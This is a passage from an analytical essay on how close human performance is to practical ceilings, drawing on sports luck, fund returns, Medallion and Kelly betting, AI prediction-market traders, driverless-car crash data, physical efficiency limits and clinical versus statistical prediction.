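Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, compared the role of luck in the four main North American leagues, using data from 2006 to 2016. Wins and losses are a noisy guide to strength, so they estimated each team's strength week by week from bookmakers' odds shortly before each game. After they removed the bookmaker's margin, the odds agreed well with how often teams won. They then simulated games between randomly chosen teams at a neutral venue and defined the "better" team as the one with the higher chance of winning beforehand.

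The first and last columns of figures below are their estimates. The Elo leads and the chances of winning a seven-game series follow from the first column, if the games are independent.

| League | Better team wins one game (median) | Equivalent Elo lead | Better team wins a best-of-seven series | Home team beats an equal opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball (NBA) | 67% | 123 | 83% | 62% |
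| American football (NFL) | 64% | 100 | 78% | 59% |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 57% | 49 | 65% | 55.5% |
| Baseball (MLB) | 56% | 42 | 63% | 54% |

In baseball, being the better team is worth only slightly more than playing at home. Lopez and colleagues found that baseball would need series of about 75 games for the stronger team to win as reliably as it does in the NBA playoffs. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimates that even over a full season, the strongest team finishes with the best record only 45% of the time in the NBA and 30–32% in the other three leagues.

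As in poker, close contests do not show that anyone is near the ceiling, because two evenly matched teams of ten-year-olds also each have a 50% chance of winning.

### The paradox of skill

When both skill and luck affect results, luck decides more of them as the competitors improve and become more alike. The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin calls this the paradox of skill. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he credited the idea to the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who wanted to know why no major-league baseball player had achieved a batting average of .400 since Ted Williams in 1941. (A player with that average gets a hit in 40% of official attempts.)

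Andres, in *Can Stephen Jay Gould's theory explain why there were no batting Triple*, reports that the league's overall batting average has stayed near .260, while the spread between players has shrunk since the early 20th century. Gould's explanation was that hitters and pitchers had improved together, which kept the average steady, and that better training and wider recruitment had made the players more alike. With the narrower spread, a hitter four standard deviations above the average in 2011 would have hit .380, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Luck Versus Skill in Investing* (2012).

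If skill and luck are independent, their variances add up:

variance of results = variance of skill + variance of luck.

Suppose that skill and luck each have a standard deviation of 10 points. Each then accounts for half of the variance in results. If the standard deviation of skill falls to 5 points, the variance of skill falls from 100 to 25, and luck now accounts for 100 / 125, or 80%. Luck's share would stay the same if every competitor improved by the same number of points, because it depends on the spread of skill and not on the average.

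Marathon times can show how much athletes have improved, which batting averages can't do because they also depend on how well pitchers perform. Mauboussin found that the winning time in the men's Olympic marathon fell by about 25 minutes between 1932 and 2008, while the gap between the winner and the runner in 20th place shrank from 40 minutes to nine.

Andres also suggests that the spread might narrow because players are approaching a "wall" of human performance. Both explanations may be partly right, and a narrow spread alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Even a real wall would be a limit on human bodies and training methods rather than on the task, since a cyclist, for example, covers the marathon distance faster than any runner.

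### Why most funds trail the market

The paradox of skill applies especially strongly to investment. A passive fund holds the whole market or follows an index, while an active fund tries to pick better investments. All investors together own the whole market, so if passive investors earn the market return, active investors as a group must earn it too, before costs. One active investor can therefore beat the market only if others do worse than it. After costs, active investors as a group must earn less than the market, even if every fund manager becomes much more skilled.

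*Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010) tested whether some managers beat the others by more than luck would explain. Fama and French studied 3,156 funds that invested mainly in US shares between 1984 and 2006. For each fund they estimated alpha, the average return beyond that of a passive portfolio with a similar mix of shares. As a group, the funds roughly matched the market before expenses and trailed it by about 1% a year after expenses.

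To find out what luck alone would produce, Fama and French subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, so that no fund had a true advantage. They then drew months at random to build 10,000 artificial histories, in which some funds did very well, but only by luck. The table compares the simulated funds with the real ones, using one of the study's two benchmarks. The figures are alphas divided by their standard errors, so that a short lucky record counts less than a long consistent one.

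| Position among all funds | Luck alone | Real funds, after expenses | Real funds, before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 5% | −1.73 | −2.74 | −2.11 |
| Middle | 0.01 | −0.60 | −0.02 |
| Top 5% | 1.72 | 1.53 | 2.05 |
| Top 1% | 2.52 | 2.40 | 3.01 |

After expenses, even the top 1% of funds had slightly lower returns than luck would have produced if every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. Before expenses, the best funds did better than luck would predict and the worst did worse, so some managers had skill and others made systematically poor choices. Fama and French estimated that true alpha before expenses had a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. The average fund charged about 1.3% a year, so a manager had to be roughly one standard deviation above average to earn back the fees.

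*Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) found that this test can miss skill even when some funds earn large risk-adjusted returns, and that a rival method, which had given more optimistic results, too often detects skill where none exists. The number of skilled managers is therefore uncertain, but nobody disputes that fees take much of what skilled managers earn. According to Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance*, Fama and French expect cheap index funds to do about as well as the top 3% of active funds.

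Recent scorecards show similar results. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of active funds investing in large US companies trailed the S&P 500 index in the first half of 2026, after 79% did so in 2025. The odds are worse over ten years. Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) found that only 13% of such funds survived the decade to June 2026 and beat the average passive fund, compared with 25% of all the active funds it covered and 45% of bond funds. Funds with lower fees again did better, with 33% of the cheapest succeeding compared with 20% of the most expensive.

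According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*, 67% of large-company portfolios run for institutions trailed the index in 2025 even before fees, so fees do not fully explain the shortfall. Most portfolios can trail because gains and losses relative to the index have to balance in dollars, not in the number of portfolios. If a few giant companies provide most of the market's rise, many portfolios that hold too little of them fall slightly behind, while a few others get far ahead.

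Funds that have done well also rarely keep doing so. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* reports that funds stayed in the top half for five years less often than they would have by chance. Advisor Perspectives' *S&P Persistence Scorecard Reveals Universal Struggles for Active Strategies* (2026) reports that no fund investing in medium-sized companies stayed in the top quarter from 2021 to the end of the five-year period. This is weaker evidence against skill than it may seem, because by luck alone only one in 256 top-quarter funds would stay there for four more years. Fama and French also warn that rankings based on short records are largely noise, so such tests could miss a modest but lasting skill.

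These results show that an ordinary professional gains little by competing with other professionals, who have similar training and information. A competitor with a very different method might gain much more, so the results don't establish where the ceiling is.

### The Medallion fund

The clearest example of such a competitor is Medallion, a fund run by Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded. The fund looks for short-lived patterns in prices and uses algorithms to trade on them, even when nobody can explain the patterns. *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) reports that, before fees, it earned an average of 66% a year from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) gives a return of 35–40% a year after the fund's very high fees.

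The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated what $100 invested at the start of 1988 would have become by the end of 2018:

| Investment | Final value |
|---|---|
| The US stock market | $1,910 |
| Perfect switching each month between shares and safe government bills | $331,288 |
| Medallion, before fees | $398.7 million |

The second row is a true ceiling for anyone who only decided each month whether to own the market. Medallion's return was about 1,200 times as large, but it was doing a different task, holding thousands of positions at a time and trading far more often. An estimate of the limits of investment skill based on the best possible monthly timing would therefore have been far too low.

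Luck is not a plausible explanation for Medallion's 31 years without a loss, and Cornell could find no convincing one. Gregory Zuckerman, who wrote a book about Simons, pointed to better data, better talent and plenty of cheap borrowed money, which multiplies the profit from a small edge. A consultant who reviewed Cornell's work thought Medallion shouldn't be compared with ordinary funds, because its business was closer to that of high-frequency trading firms.

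### The arithmetic of a 50.75% chance

According to Zuckerman's book, Robert Mercer, a former head of Renaissance, told a friend that its Medallion fund was right on 50.75% of its trades and that "you can make billions that way". The figure is a useful example of how much a small edge can be worth, though it is second-hand and doesn't account for whether winning trades were larger than losing ones.

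Suppose a trader gains or loses the full stake on each bet and has a 50.75% chance of winning. The average profit per bet is 0.5075 − 0.4925 = 0.015 of the stake, or 1.5 cents per dollar. The next table assumes a fixed stake of $1 and no trading costs.

| Bets | Average profit | Standard deviation | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.50 | $10 | 52% |
| 1,000 | $15 | $32 | 67% |
| 10,000 | $150 | $100 | 93% |
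| 100,000 | $1,500 | $316 | Almost 100% |

After 100 bets, the trader also has an 8% chance of being exactly level, so a record of that length is almost no evidence of whether the trader has an edge. As with a good poker player, the edge shows only over a long series of bets.

A trader who reinvests the profits can do much better than this, but has to decide how much to stake. The Kelly rule gives the fraction of one's money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. For an even bet with a winning chance p, the fraction is

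f = 2p − 1,

which is 1.5% here. The average growth in the logarithm of the trader's money is then

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f) ≈ f² / 2 ≈ 0.00011 per bet.

The median gain is about 1% after 100 bets and 12% after 1,000. After 10,000 bets the trader typically has 3.1 times the original sum, and after 100,000 about 77,000 times. Quartr's *Renaissance Technologies and the Medallion Fund* says that Medallion's early trading system used the Kelly rule to set its stakes. Under these idealised assumptions, about 4,500 bets a year would produce growth of 66%.

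A trader who follows the rule still has a 23% chance of having less money after 10,000 bets than at the start, because losses and gains of the same percentage do not cancel out. A trader with the same edge who stakes too much, at 5% per bet, will typically lose more than 99% of their money over 10,000 bets.

A second trader who wins 51.5% of the time has twice this trader's edge. Over 100 bets, the second trader wins less than one more bet on average, a difference few observers would notice. But the growth rate depends on the square of the edge. With Kelly stakes, the second trader typically has 90 times the original sum after 10,000 bets, while the first has three times. If 51.5% were the best anyone could do, the first trader would be within a percentage point of the ceiling but still miss most of the available money.

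Costs can cancel an edge just as easily. Bookmakers' margins averaged 1.93% in the data that Lopez and colleagues used. At that margin, a bettor on evenly matched games must win about 50.97% of the time to break even, so someone who wins 50.75% loses money over time. A small improvement in prediction or a small cut in costs can determine whether an edge is worth anything.

### Why an edge stops growing

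Medallion stayed at around $10 billion. It has been closed to outside investors since 1993, and it pays out its profits instead of reinvesting them. If it could have reinvested everything at 66% a year, $10 billion would have become about $1.6 trillion in ten years. Cornell's $398.7 million therefore measures skill, not an amount an investor could have made by leaving money in the fund.

A fund's own trades limit how much it can earn from an edge. When it buys something that is too cheap, its purchases push the price up, and beyond a certain amount there is no profit left. The Economist's *How Jim Simons became the most successful investor of all time* explains that short-term patterns offer larger opportunities but have room for less money. Renaissance also runs funds for outside investors, which trade over longer periods. In 2018 two of them returned 8.5% and 3.2%, while Medallion returned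 76%. The firm had a huge advantage in short-term trading but little in longer-term trading, despite using much of the same expertise in both.

Competition also limits what an edge is worth. Campbell Harvey, who co-wrote the 2022 study of fund skill, expects that other firms will eventually discover Medallion's methods and that its extra returns will then shrink. The Economist reports that Renaissance tries to delay this by trading a pattern so heavily that others can no longer detect it in the price.

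However, competition can't remove every profit, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in 1980. If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, research would earn nothing, and since it costs money, nobody would do it. But then prices could not reflect what research would have revealed. Prices must therefore stay wrong by enough for research to cover its costs.

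Suppose it costs $1 million a year to study a group of companies properly. If mistakes in their share prices offer a profit of $5 million, more analysts will start to study them, and their trades will shrink the mistakes. Once the profit available to another analyst falls below $1 million, no one else has a reason to join, and the rest of the mistakes remain. If a machine can do the same research for $10,000, many of those mistakes become worth correcting. The first firm with such a machine can earn a great deal, but once all its rivals have one, prices are more accurate and most of the extra profit is gone.

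The money left for a new competitor in a market therefore depends on how much research costs existing competitors. A price that no human analyst can profitably correct may still be wrong, so the fact that most professionals fail to beat the market doesn't show that a cheaper or faster analyst would also fail.

### AI traders on prediction markets

AI forecasting firms have recently reported profits that fit this pattern. In July 2026, Scott Alexander described in Astral Codex Ten what two founders had told him. One, from Preseen, said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on real events. The other, from FutureSearch, said his firm was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell, and was beating Kalshi and its rival Polymarket by similar margins.

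These accounts come from the firms themselves, and both have something to sell. Alexander believed them but acknowledged that the stock market result could be luck. That is hard to judge without knowing how long the record is and how much the returns varied. If a portfolio with no skill behind it has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points a year, it has about a one in ten chance of beating the market by 25 points in any given year. Mauboussin warns that people notice a strategy's successes and overlook those who tried something similar and failed, and founders whose AIs lost money have less reason to talk about it.

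The Kalshi result is a gain of about 57,000 times, which is harder to attribute to luck. With Kelly stakes, about 2,200 even bets won 55% of the time would typically produce the same growth. Alexander says that AIs can bet on hundreds of markets a week, so they could place that many bets in seven months. This is only a rough check, because real bets overlap and rarely pay exactly even money, but it shows that an AI could make such a profit while being only slightly more accurate than the market price.

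Speed and diligence may matter more here than better judgement. A skilled person might spend several hours looking for a badly priced market and several more estimating the right probability, and then be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can repeat the process all week. Alexander thought the best AIs were perhaps very slightly ahead of the best people in finance. Preseen's program had recently beaten every human in Market Pulse, a financial forecasting tournament.

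Alexander asked the Preseen founder whether he could repeat his return, which would have turned $2 million into more than $100 billion. The founder said no, because the easy money on Kalshi was limited and his AI had already taken it. Other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for what was left. Within seven months, he had run into both of Medallion's problems, a market that was too small and rivals with the same methods.

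Alexander expects that if AIs keep improving, skilled people will no longer be able to make steady money on prediction markets. The AIs would then compete with one another for the money that casual sports bettors lose.

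## Puzzles, driving and engines: practical skills close to a limit

Small differences in error rates add up over many repetitions of a task, just as a trader can get rich by using a small edge thousands of times. A worker who performs a task correctly 99.9% of the time seems to have almost no room to improve, since perfection would add only 0.1 percentage points. But a second worker who succeeds 99.99% of the time makes only a tenth as many mistakes. If a job consists of 1,000 such tasks and one mistake ruins it, the first worker completes 37% of jobs and the second completes 90%.

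How close people are to a ceiling therefore depends on what one measures.

### The Rubik's cube

Grace listed reliably solving a Rubik's cube among the tasks with little room for improvement, and practised solvers succeed almost every time. They have more room to improve their speed and the number of turns they use.

A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. *God's Number is 20*, by Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues, presents a computer proof from 2010 that every position can be solved in 20 turns or fewer, counting any rotation of one face as a turn. Some positions need all 20. The researchers divided the positions into about two billion sets and used symmetry and overlaps to eliminate most of the sets. For each position in the remaining sets, a program looked for a solution of at most 20 turns, which is much quicker than finding the shortest one.

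Speed solvers typically use 50 to 60 turns, because they solve the cube in stages with memorised sequences. People use far fewer turns when they have time to think. In contests for the fewest turns, competitors have an hour. A typical position needs about 18 turns, and in 2019 Sebastiano Tronto found a solution of 16 in one of these contests.

The record for a single solve of a Rubik's Cube is 2.51 seconds, which Xuanyi Geng of China set in October 2026, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to solve a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle cube*. Competitors get 15 seconds to inspect the cube before the clock starts, according to *3x3 Rubik's Cube*. Guinness World Records' *Fastest average time to solve a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle cube* lists Yiheng Wang's record average as 3.51 seconds, from five solves with the fastest and slowest left out. The single record shows no clear sign of levelling off.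 It fell by about 7% a year between August 2003 and February 2026, according to cuberoot.me's *3x3 Speedcubing*, and Geng then cut it by another 9%.

In 2025, a robot built by students at Purdue University solved a Rubik's Cube in 0.103 seconds, far faster than people can. Most of its advantage is mechanical. A person who solves the cube in 3.5 seconds with 50 turns makes about 14 turns a second. If that person were intelligent enough to find a 20-turn solution while inspecting the cube beforehand, and turned at the same speed, the solve would take 1.4 seconds. That is 2.5 times as fast, but the robot would still be almost 14 times as fast as the improved solver.

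### Drawing short routes

The travelling salesperson problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. Ten points allow 181,440 tours, and 15 points allow about 40 billion, yet people find good tours by eye. On maps that the psychologists James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod devised, volunteers' tours averaged 2.7% longer than the shortest for 10 points and 8.2% longer for 20 points.

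Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, tested larger maps. They gave 40 volunteers one map of each size from 10 to 120 points and told them after each attempt how much longer their tour was than the best known one. The average excess grew with the number of points, then levelled off at about 11% beyond 70 points. The volunteers took only about 1.7 seconds more for each additional point, so they can't have compared more than a tiny fraction of the possible tours. The true excess may be slightly larger, because the researchers estimated the shortest tours with a method that isn't guaranteed to find them.

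The same tours from MacGregor and Ormerod's experiments look almost perfect when compared with random ones, beating 99.9% of them on average. But 0.1% of all the tours through 20 points is still about 60 trillion. Other researchers combined many people's tours into one, using only the order in which each person had linked the points. Across all their maps, the combined tours were on average better than those of the best individual.

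An 11% gap would be expensive for a delivery firm. If each of its 1,000 vans drove 111 miles a day on a route that could be 100 miles long, the extra distance would cost $3.3 million a year, assuming $1 a mile and 300 working days. Most real firms already use routing software, so a smarter planner could not save them that much. Specialised programs have found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of points. Real routes also have to allow for traffic and delivery times, so the shortest tour is not always the best one.

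### Driverless cars and human drivers

Human drivers look close to perfect when judged by the miles they drive safely. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) reports an estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. At 12,000 miles a year, that is one death for every 7,600 years of driving. The rate fell to an estimated 0.99 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026). But Americans drive so much that about 36,640 people died on the roads in 2025.

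The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, reviewed more than 5,000 crashes to estimate how many automation could prevent. Its *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) reports that failure to notice a hazard was the only driver error in 23% of them, and that another 10% involved a driver who was drunk, ill, asleep or otherwise incapacitated. The researchers expected driverless cars to prevent this third of crashes just by seeing well and staying alert. To prevent the rest, the cars would also have to predict other road users better, handle emergencies better or take fewer risks than people do.

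Driverless cars have since driven enough miles to test such estimates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million miles driven by robotaxis from Alphabet's company Waymo. Among the crash types it compared, it found the largest reduction relative to human benchmarks in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

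In *Rise of the machines*, an independent study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same areas, excluding motorways. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the government, whereas people report only some of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each company report and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported. This left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars.

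| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 32% (25–40%) |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 9% (2–37%) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 60% (35–103%) |
| Side-on or angled collision | 0.46 | 1.18 | 39% (26–59%) |
| Sideswipe | 0.18 | 0.77 | 23% (12–45%) |
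| Only one vehicle involved | 0.08 | 0.54 | 15% (6–40%) |
| Collision with a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 119% (38–369%) |
| Any type, with non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 19% (11–32%) |

Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of this kind per mile than human drivers. For someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, that would mean going from one crash every 20 years to one every 65. The improvement is negligible when measured as the share of miles driven without such a crash, which was 99.9996% for people and 99.9999% for Waymo's cars.

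The reduction is about twice the one-third that IIHS expected from better perception and constant alertness alone. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2020 review covered crashes that were more serious and was based on a future in which every car was driverless. Still, the difference suggests that Waymo's cars avoid some of the risks people choose to take, as well as lapses of attention.

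Waymo's own more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, close to the 81% that Teoh and colleagues found. The underlying rates differ much more. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, two and a half times the IIHS figure, partly because it adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. It also counts more injury crashes for its own cars, so the two differences largely cancel out in the percentage reduction.

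The extra miles also settle some questions that the smaller sample left open. Teoh and colleagues' sample included only three collisions with cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo did better or worse than people. Waymo now reports nine cyclist crashes with injuries, compared with 65 expected for human drivers, and about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with 58. Allowing only for chance, the 95% interval for the count of serious crashes is roughly 0.6 to 9, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99% if the human estimate is right.

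Deaths are harder to assess because they are rare. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one in three chance of avoiding any. At the national rate, even 271 million miles of driving would result in only about three deaths.

#### What the comparison measures

Empty cars account for part of the reduction in injuries. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes involved a car with nobody in it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of all companies' driverless cars with a national sample of crashes of human-driven cars. Above a certain severity, 28% of the driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the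 gap. Empty cars do not explain the 68% reduction in crashes of all severities.

The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, who crash more often than sober, attentive ones. Teoh and colleagues note that they compared Waymo with how people actually drive, not how well they could. Much of Waymo's advantage may therefore come from never drinking or looking at a phone, which takes no great intelligence. The results apply only to one company in a few cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco, and in Austin there were too few crashes to draw a conclusion.

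With these reservations, the comparison gives a rough lower limit on how much human driving could be improved on. On the roads studied, about two-thirds of the crashes that average human drivers would have had were avoidable, and a perfect driver might have avoided more.

Many of the remaining crashes are largely out of the car's control. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but would make up only about 17% for human drivers on the same routes. Jang found that in the more severe collisions of this type, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers as a group, the two happen equally often. A better driver can do little about a distracted person behind, so the ceiling on one car's safety depends on who is driving the others. If all cars were driverless, many of these crashes would probably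 disappear.

### Heat engines and the Carnot limit

In engineering, a greater intelligence should be compared with the accumulated work of a whole profession, which leaves less room for improvement than one person's skill would. Physics also sets some of the limits, so engineers can calculate how close existing designs come to those limits.

A heat engine turns heat into work, as a power station does when it burns gas to drive a turbine. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the temperatures between which an engine operates limit its efficiency. In modern terms,

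maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. The gas entering the best turbines is at about 1,600 °C, or 1,873 kelvin. If the surroundings are at 15 °C, or 288 kelvin, the limit is about 85%. The best gas-fired power stations, which use the turbine's exhaust heat to run a second turbine on steam, reach about 64%.

The first practical steam engines, in the early 18th century, turned about 1% of the energy in their coal into work. Engineers have since improved efficiency more than sixtyfold, but at present temperatures they can improve it by at most another third. In practice the possible gain is smaller, because an engine that reached Carnot's limit would have to run infinitely slowly and so would produce no power.

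Small efficiency gains can still save a lot of money. Raising a power station's efficiency from 64% to 65% cuts its fuel use by 1.5%. For a one-gigawatt station running 8,000 hours a year, with gas at $30 per megawatt-hour, that saves almost $6 million a year.

The ceiling can also move. Better alloys and cooling have let engineers run turbines hotter, which raises both the Carnot limit and the turbines' actual efficiency. A fuel cell produces electricity directly from a chemical reaction and is not a heat engine, so Carnot's limit does not apply to it.

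### Error-correcting codes and the Shannon limit

Radio links and cables pick up noise, which corrupts some of the data. A sender can add redundant bits that let the receiver detect and correct the errors, but these take up part of the link's capacity. In 1948, the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much data a noisy link can carry reliably. For a common type of noise, the limit in bits per second is

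C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the bandwidth in hertz and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. With a bandwidth of one million hertz and a signal 15 times as strong as the noise, C is four million bits per second. Below this rate, a suitable code can make errors as rare as anyone likes. Above it, no code can.

Shannon proved that good codes exist but did not provide practical ones, and engineers took about half a century to get close to his limit. In 2001, Sae-Young Chung and colleagues designed a code that in theory needs only about 0.1% more signal power than the minimum, so even an unlimited intelligence could reduce the power needed by only about that much.

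Codes get this close only when they process data in very long blocks, which causes delay. Chung and colleagues tested theirs with blocks of ten million bits. At 10,000 bits per second, a typical rate for a compressed phone call, one block would take more than a quarter of an hour to send. Calls need short blocks, for which the achievable limit is lower and the best code is harder to find.

Shannon's limit also applies only to a given link. Wireless networks have become many times faster since 2001, mainly because engineers gave them more bandwidth, more antennas and more closely spaced base stations.

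## Doctors, judges and statistical formulas

Engineers can calculate how close a turbine is to its maximum efficiency, but no equation gives the maximum accuracy for a doctor predicting whether a patient will recover, or for a judge predicting whether a defendant will return to court. Researchers can still test whether another method predicts better from the same information. If a simple formula does, the expert is below the ceiling, even if nobody knows where the ceiling is.

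### Meehl's question

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked how professionals should combine the facts they have about a person. A parole board that knows a prisoner's age, offence and record can think the case over and form a judgement, which Meehl called the clinical method, or put the facts into an equation or a table, which is the statistical method. His question was only about combining facts, however they were collected, so a formula can include a psychiatrist's impression of a patient as a score.

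*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces comparisons of expert and statistical prediction back to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess listed 21 factors and counted how many were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons, and the statistical method had done at least as well as the experts in all of them.

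*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the largest review. It covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour, in which formulas and other fixed procedures were on average about 10% more accurate than professionals. By Grove and Meehl's count, formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, professionals were more accurate in eight, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. Studies were counted as level unless the difference was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The eight studies that favoured professionals had nothing obvious in common, and the professionals' experience and training made little difference.

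Professionals did about as well as the formula in nearly half the studies. However, in most studies they had more information than the formula used, and they never had less.

### Why a copy of an expert can beat the expert

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 861 patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of the 11 scores that best matched that psychologist's ratings. For 86% of the psychologists, the model predicted the true diagnoses better than the psychologist did, even though those diagnoses were not used to fit it.

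| Predictor | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Formula that adds three scores and subtracts two | 0.44 |
| Best-fitting weighted sum of all 11 scores | 0.46 |

A correlation of 0 means that the predictions are useless, and 1 means that they are perfect. Goldberg explained the models' success with two equations:

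accuracy of the model = G × Rₑ

accuracy of the expert = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

Here Rₑ is the accuracy of the best weighted sum, and G measures how closely the expert's weighting agrees with it. Rₛ measures how closely the expert's ratings follow the expert's own weighting, and C measures any valid insight that a weighted sum misses. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The model's accuracy is then 0.31, and the expert's is 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29, close to the observed 0.28. Departing from their own weighting lowered the psychologists' accuracy by about 0.07, and the insights that a weighted sum misses raised it by only 0.05.

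Goldberg blamed boredom, fatigue and distraction, which lead people to judge the same case differently on different days. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists cancels out much of this inconsistency. A model of the average rating was no better than the average itself, which supports Goldberg's explanation.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) showed that the expert's weights hardly mattered. He and a colleague tested models that gave every factor the same weight, and models with random weights in which only the direction of each factor, for or against, was fixed. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome. The last column is for models with weights fitted to past outcomes and tested on new cases.

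| Task | Experts or students | Models of them | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

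Equal weights work because moderate changes in the weights barely change the ranking. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Fitted weights can do worse than equal ones, because in a small sample some factors look important by luck. Dawes put the minimum for fitting weights at 15 or 20 cases per factor. Equal weights predicted better in the grades data, which had nine cases per factor, while fitted weights predicted much better in the psychiatric data, which had 78.

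Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to measure and bad at combining the measurements. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored several features of each and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the doctors' own scores did. These experts were well below the ceiling, and combining their scores consistently closed part of the gap without requiring greater intelligence.

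### Whether the tests favour formulas

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl's result applies to problems with few possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and a score averaged over many cases. For such problems, statistical theory favours the formula. Suppose that 70% of prisoners with a certain record succeed on parole. A rule that predicts success for all of them is right 70% of the time. A psychiatrist who predicts failure for 30% of them, but cannot tell which ones will fail, is right 58% of the time.

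An expert may also know something that the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week because he goes every week, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula.

Grove and Meehl reply that professionals in most of the studies had extra information and so could have spotted such exceptions. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted new college students' grades using each student's aptitude score, school record, several other tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. An equation that used only the aptitude score and school record did as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. Experts presumably do spot some real exceptions, but they also treat some ordinary cases as exceptions.

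This is a good reply for questions that recur in the same form, such as whether to grant parole. It is weaker when nobody has listed the possible answers in advance, as when a doctor sees a patient with a puzzling illness.

### Large gaps below a low ceiling

A dean considering graduate admissions wrote to Dawes that a formula's predictions correlated only 0.4 with later success, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee's, and added, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that the dean was assuming someone could predict the rest. The students were all bright and about 20 years old, and much of what would happen to them depended on chance.

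An expert can fall well short of the best achievable result even when that result is itself poor. The committee's failure shows that it used its information badly, but the formula's low correlation may mean that nobody could have done well with that information.

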